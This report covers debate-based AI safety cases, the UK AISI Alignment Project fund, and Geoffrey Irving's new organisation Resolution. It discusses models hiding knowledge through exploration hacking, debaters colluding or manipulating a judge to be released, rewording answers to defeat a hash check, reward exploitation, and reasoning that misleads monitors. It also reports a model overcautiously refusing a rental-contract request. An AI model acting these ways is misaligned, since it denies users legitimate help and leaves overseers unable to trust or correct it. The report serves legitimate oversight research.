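Another commenter criticized the exploration guarantees, using the example of a model that knows a password people could verify but that it would never produce by chance. A guarantee strong enough to cover this case would ensure that the model reveals anything it knows that people can check, which seemed to the commenter nearly as hard as alignment. The commenter added that further training might keep improving the debaters, so nobody could tell when they were good enough, but did think that ordinary methods could handle some exploration hacking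 at some levels of capability. In the discussion of the agenda, a member of the institute's team was more hopeful. The sketch had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the alignment problem, and the team member found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable. The password example is a strong reply to that hope, since exploration hacking could be a well-defined problem and still be very hard to solve.

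A third objection was that the debaters, the simulated judge, or all of them together might persuade someone to let them out, and that two superhuman debaters might compete in manipulating the judge instead of informing them. The same commenter doubted that there would be much time between AI systems capable enough to help and radically superhuman ones. One of the sketch's authors agreed that the low-stakes claim was its weakest part and called it a stop-gap. The author expected a period in which control measures could contain the agent while debate caught subtler sabotage, and thought that recursive debate favoured honesty because a single inconsistency can lose the game. Experiments were still needed to find out how real models would behave.

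The sketch gives a more definite answer on collusion between the debaters. If Bob deliberately ignores a flaw in Alice's argument, he gives up reward, so an exploration guarantee would expose him. The safety case therefore depends even more on that guarantee, which is still missing. The sketch covers collusion with the judge in less detail, though it suggests that the judge could be a much less capable model and so less able to collude.

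Charlie Steiner asked why anyone needs debate where human input is already good enough. The author replied with the usual arguments for debate, that criticisms are easier to evaluate than to find and that judges rule on only one small subclaim.

### After the sketch

One commenter suggested that debate could not settle the most important questions, such as whether it is safe to deploy the next model, because the answer depends on how a complicated world will respond. A year later, three of the sketch's four authors reached a related conclusion in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that existing protocols, including debate, may not work for an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

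The difficulty is combining evidence. In the original debate proposal, a conclusion follows from its parts by deduction, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer starts with a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and that each of ten reassuring papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and are uninformative if it is false, the chance is still about 10%. Even if each paper held up in its own debate, the developer could still wrongly treat them as independent.

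This does not refute the sketch, but it limits what the sketch can contribute to its main purpose. The sketch uses debate to check an agent's individual answers, actions and papers, while a company that automates alignment research also has to decide what all the papers together imply about its next model. The 2026 paper calls for new protocols that handle correlated uncertainty, and for experiments that test whether those protocols help non-experts.

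No developer appears to have used a debate-based safety case since May 2025. By then, Google DeepMind had committed to writing safety cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI to writing similar documents, for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. These documents can rely on arguments other than debate. Buhl and colleagues did not expect quick adoption. They wrote that the argument was not strong with current techniques and that developers would need much better ones before relying on it.

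## Grants, departures and a new organisation, 2025 to 2026

UK AISI's May 2025 agenda contained far more open problems than its alignment team could work on. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund, the Alignment Project, to pay outside researchers to tackle some of them. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and came with computing power and advice from the alignment team.

The fund opened with over £15 million. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in this area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions,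 shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Anthropic has backed the fund since its launch, so both it and OpenAI help pay for a programme that covers debate and prover-verifier games. Their funding is weak evidence of which approach they prefer. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence how the fund selects projects. Google DeepMind, the third company discussed here, is not among the backers.

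Canada's AI Safety Institute, an early partner, and Australia's, which joined in February 2026, also contribute to the fund. The fund pools its money, so their support doesn't show a preference for either approach. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* does not list the American or Singaporean institutes as backers, though they could be doing related research of their own.

### The problems on offer

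The fund's research agenda covers fields from economics to cryptography and is especially detailed on debate. UK AISI told applicants that this detail reflected its teams' work so far and was not a ranking. Also in the agenda, UK AISI called debate "among the most promising candidates" for a robust oversight method, but acknowledged that every existing protocol was insufficient in some way.

Several problems concern repairs to prover-estimator debate. In that protocol, Bob gives probabilities and never argues back, so one problem is to restore counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscated arguments. Another concerns questions that have no perfect answer, such as which experiment a researcher should run next. The existing theorems guarantee nothing for these questions, so the debate could produce any answer. UK AISI would like a definition of honesty that is weaker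 than correctness, so that the debate would at least return the model's best guess.

A model with many acceptable answers could also pick one that serves a hidden purpose, much as Holland and colleagues feared. The agenda discusses limiting this freedom with a hash, a short code computed from a text. The developer would accept only answers whose hash has a set value. But if there were 1,000 possible values, the model could find a match by rewording its preferred answer about 1,000 times. A working method would have to restrict the answer's substance, not only its wording.

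UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* contains the questions about human judges, including whether raters do better when they discuss an answer first, take more time or question the model, and whether developers should give more weight to confident raters. Earlier experiments had mixed results on confidence. Weighting votes by confidence helped the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, but Bowman and colleagues' participants were often wrong when they were almost certain.

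UK AISI also wants people to play the debaters in protocols that language models cannot yet carry out, starting with prover-estimator debate. Cross-examination is harder to test this way because it relies on questioning a saved copy of a debater from earlier in the debate, which is impossible with human debaters.

Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, support this search for provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason, quoted by UK AISI, is that a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. The same concern applies to debate, since models will learn in training to exploit any weakness in the judge that increases their reward.

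### Some of the funded projects

The project closest to legibility training is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the fund. One component of the system proposes hypotheses and another, the verifier, checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which UK AISI says should keep the reasoning more transparent. That may not be enough, however, since the unintelligible solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment were also in English. LawZero also trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues its own aims.

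John Duchi of Stanford leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The project bears on the quality of the human judgements that every oversight method starts from. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Guan and colleagues' rewinding protocol already uses forced forgetting to stop a prover from adjusting its answers to earlier questions.

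### Irving leaves the institute

By June 2026 Geoffrey Irving had left as the institute's chief scientist. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he left because it was better for his partner to return to the United States. He still thinks highly of government work, and argued that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or non-profits, where he thinks an additional person makes more difference.

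Irving co-founded a non-profit called Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution. His co-founders included Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the institute's alignment team, and four people from Timaeus, a research organisation that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. More staff from both groups joined them. Irving and Pfau had written the safety case sketch based on debate with two other people.

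Resolution's founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. In its launch post, the organisation said it aimed to raise $100–150 million at first and at least ten times as much later, if it could show that it was exploring many lines of research at once.

### Why Irving thinks alignment is not on track

Irving thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will most likely arrive within two to three years, though he accepts it could take ten or twenty. He sees the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as variations on one strategy, which is to train models to have a good character, have them help supervise themselves as they improve, and monitor them closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will.

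His main reason is that all the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in many ways. He expects an abrupt change when models pass human level and people no longer understand the work they are judging. A model that is good enough at that point might keep its own training on course. Otherwise, it might exploit its reward more with each round.

Google DeepMind's plan assumes that capabilities will grow without sudden jumps, so that developers can retest their methods as capabilities improve. Irving's worry applies even if growth is smooth, because capabilities could pass the point where a judge can follow the work, and a fairly small increase could make the judge's verdicts unreliable.

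Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot project at DeepMind in about 2022. The model had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after the team trained it on poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. Tom Reed, the interviewer, suggested that more capable models would not make such a crude mistake. Irving replied that Anthropic's Claude Fable had recently refused to help with his rental contract because it mistook the request for a cyberattack. His example shows that capable models still misjudge unfamiliar requests, but excessive caution is weak evidence for the more dangerous failure he has in mind.

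Reed also pointed out that people had trained superhuman Go programs without disaster. Irving answered that a program trained only against a fixed, weak opponent learns moves that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. A model trained against a weak judge could learn bad habits in the same way, as the models in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment did. Strong Go programs avoid the problem by playing copies of themselves, so the opponent improves as they do. Debate borrows this idea, but it relies on a judge who may not improve at all to decide the winner, while Go has rules for that.

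### His view of debate in 2026

Irving is still committed to research on scalable oversight, but he told 80,000 Hours that none of the methods in use definitely works at scale. When models argue, he said, their accuracy falls after a couple of turns, while people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Experiments with current models therefore reveal little about debates between superhuman ones. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that more rounds of debate did not make judges more accurate.

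Irving also said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." This is consistent with the proof he co-wrote that prover-estimator debate can cope with them, because the theorem covers only stable arguments and does not show that training will find an estimator good enough to play Bob's part. Irving thinks amplification and Constitutional AI could meet the same obstacle once people can no longer supervise reliably, though he isn't certain.

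Irving also doubts that written reasoning will reliably show what a model is doing. People often guess an answer by intuition and then produce a convincing explanation, and he thinks models do the same. This is a greater problem for chain-of-thought monitoring than for legible solutions, because a monitor looking for bad intentions needs the text to reflect what the model did.

### A portfolio in which debate is one bet

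Resolution plans to pursue several research areas at once because its founders know of none that is highly likely to succeed alone. It lists scalable oversight alongside learning theory, game theory, the study of personas, and heuristic arguments, which include methods for estimating the probability of rare failures. Irving later added philosophy.

The founders expect these areas to fill gaps in each other. The safety case sketch needed evidence that training reaches the honest equilibrium of the debate game, but offered little. Learning theory, which studies what neural networks learn and when, might show which equilibria training can reach. It might also identify the stages of training at which a developer can best influence a model, but it cannot determine what behaviour to aim for, which scalable oversight could supply.

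Research on personas starts from the observation that a model's traits tend to change together. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, for example, it also began to praise dictators. OpenAI has found that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread too. Irving hopes that developers could preserve a good persona as a model surpasses human ability, so that people would have to judge less of its work directly. He cautions that heavy training may disrupt the links between traits, and that a superhuman persona must differ from the human-level one it grew from.

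One UK AISI paper illustrates that risk. Irving says that David Africa and his colleagues found that training a model to be consistent can accidentally make its chain of thought less legible. A separate paper avoided the damage with much lighter training, which only matched statistics between the model's modes of behaviour. Consistency training is one of the few proposed substitutes for human labels, but a developer who uses it that way might lose the readable reasoning that monitors rely on. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* calls it "unsupervised scalable oversight" and warns that some versions could cause misalignment.

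### Proofs as a filter for automated research

Resolution keeps the May 2025 agenda's interest in asymptotic guarantees and still uses debate as its example. However, it plans to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then move real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

The larger change is that AI systems would do more of the work. The agenda tried to attract human specialists to well-defined problems, which Irving described as a bet on building up the field. He described Resolution as a shift towards AI systems. He thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a proof can be checked, which gives an AI system a clear signal of success. Benchmarks provided a similar signal in Anthropic's automated research.

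The founders accept that a valid proof can still be useless if it rests on the wrong definitions. They write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They therefore want to test theories by experiment too, with people guiding the choice of problems. They also plan to have models from different families check each other's work. This might catch errors missed by Anthropic's arrangement, which uses copies of one model as both researcher and monitor.

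Resolution is investing heavily in automation, but they are not confident that it will work in time. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which describes in detail how the method could fail. Two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Pfau, co-wrote that paper.

The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to the best models. They stayed independent partly because they believe the companies' safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. They also want to be free to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles.

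### The institute without its debate theorists

UK AISI still has an alignment team, which offers support to the fund's grantees. When Reed asked what the institute would do in the years before superintelligence, Irving named tests of dangerous capabilities, protections against misuse and loss of control, and advice to policymakers. He did not mention debate or alignment theory. His answer is a former colleague's expectation, not an official plan, but the institute has lost two of the main contributors to its work on debate, Irving and Pfau.

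In February 2026 UK AISI expected to open a second round of applications to the fund that summer. It now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant programmes.
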